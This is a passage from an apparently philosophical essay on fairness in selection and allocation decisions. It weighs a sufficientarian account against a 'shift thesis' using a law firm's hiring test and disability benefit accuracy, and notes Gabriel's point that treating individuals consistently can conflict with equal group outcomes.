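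Sufficientarians could say that having enough includes being respected as an equal, and that the women lack this respect. This works if such rejections are common enough to lower women's standing, but one unfair firm in an otherwise fair society might not lower it. The shift thesis gives a simpler answer because it lets fair competition matter above the threshold, as in the case of schooling. A public agency could then guarantee a minimum accuracy for every group that claims disability benefit, and an employer could be required to give equally qualified applicants equal chances.

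Requiring fair competition above the minimum doesn't settle every case, because fairness has more than one meaning. Gabriel acknowledges that treating individuals consistently can conflict with giving groups similar outcomes. If women have had fewer chances to gain the experience the law firm asks for, the same test will shortlist them at a lower rate than men, and equalising the rates will require different tests.
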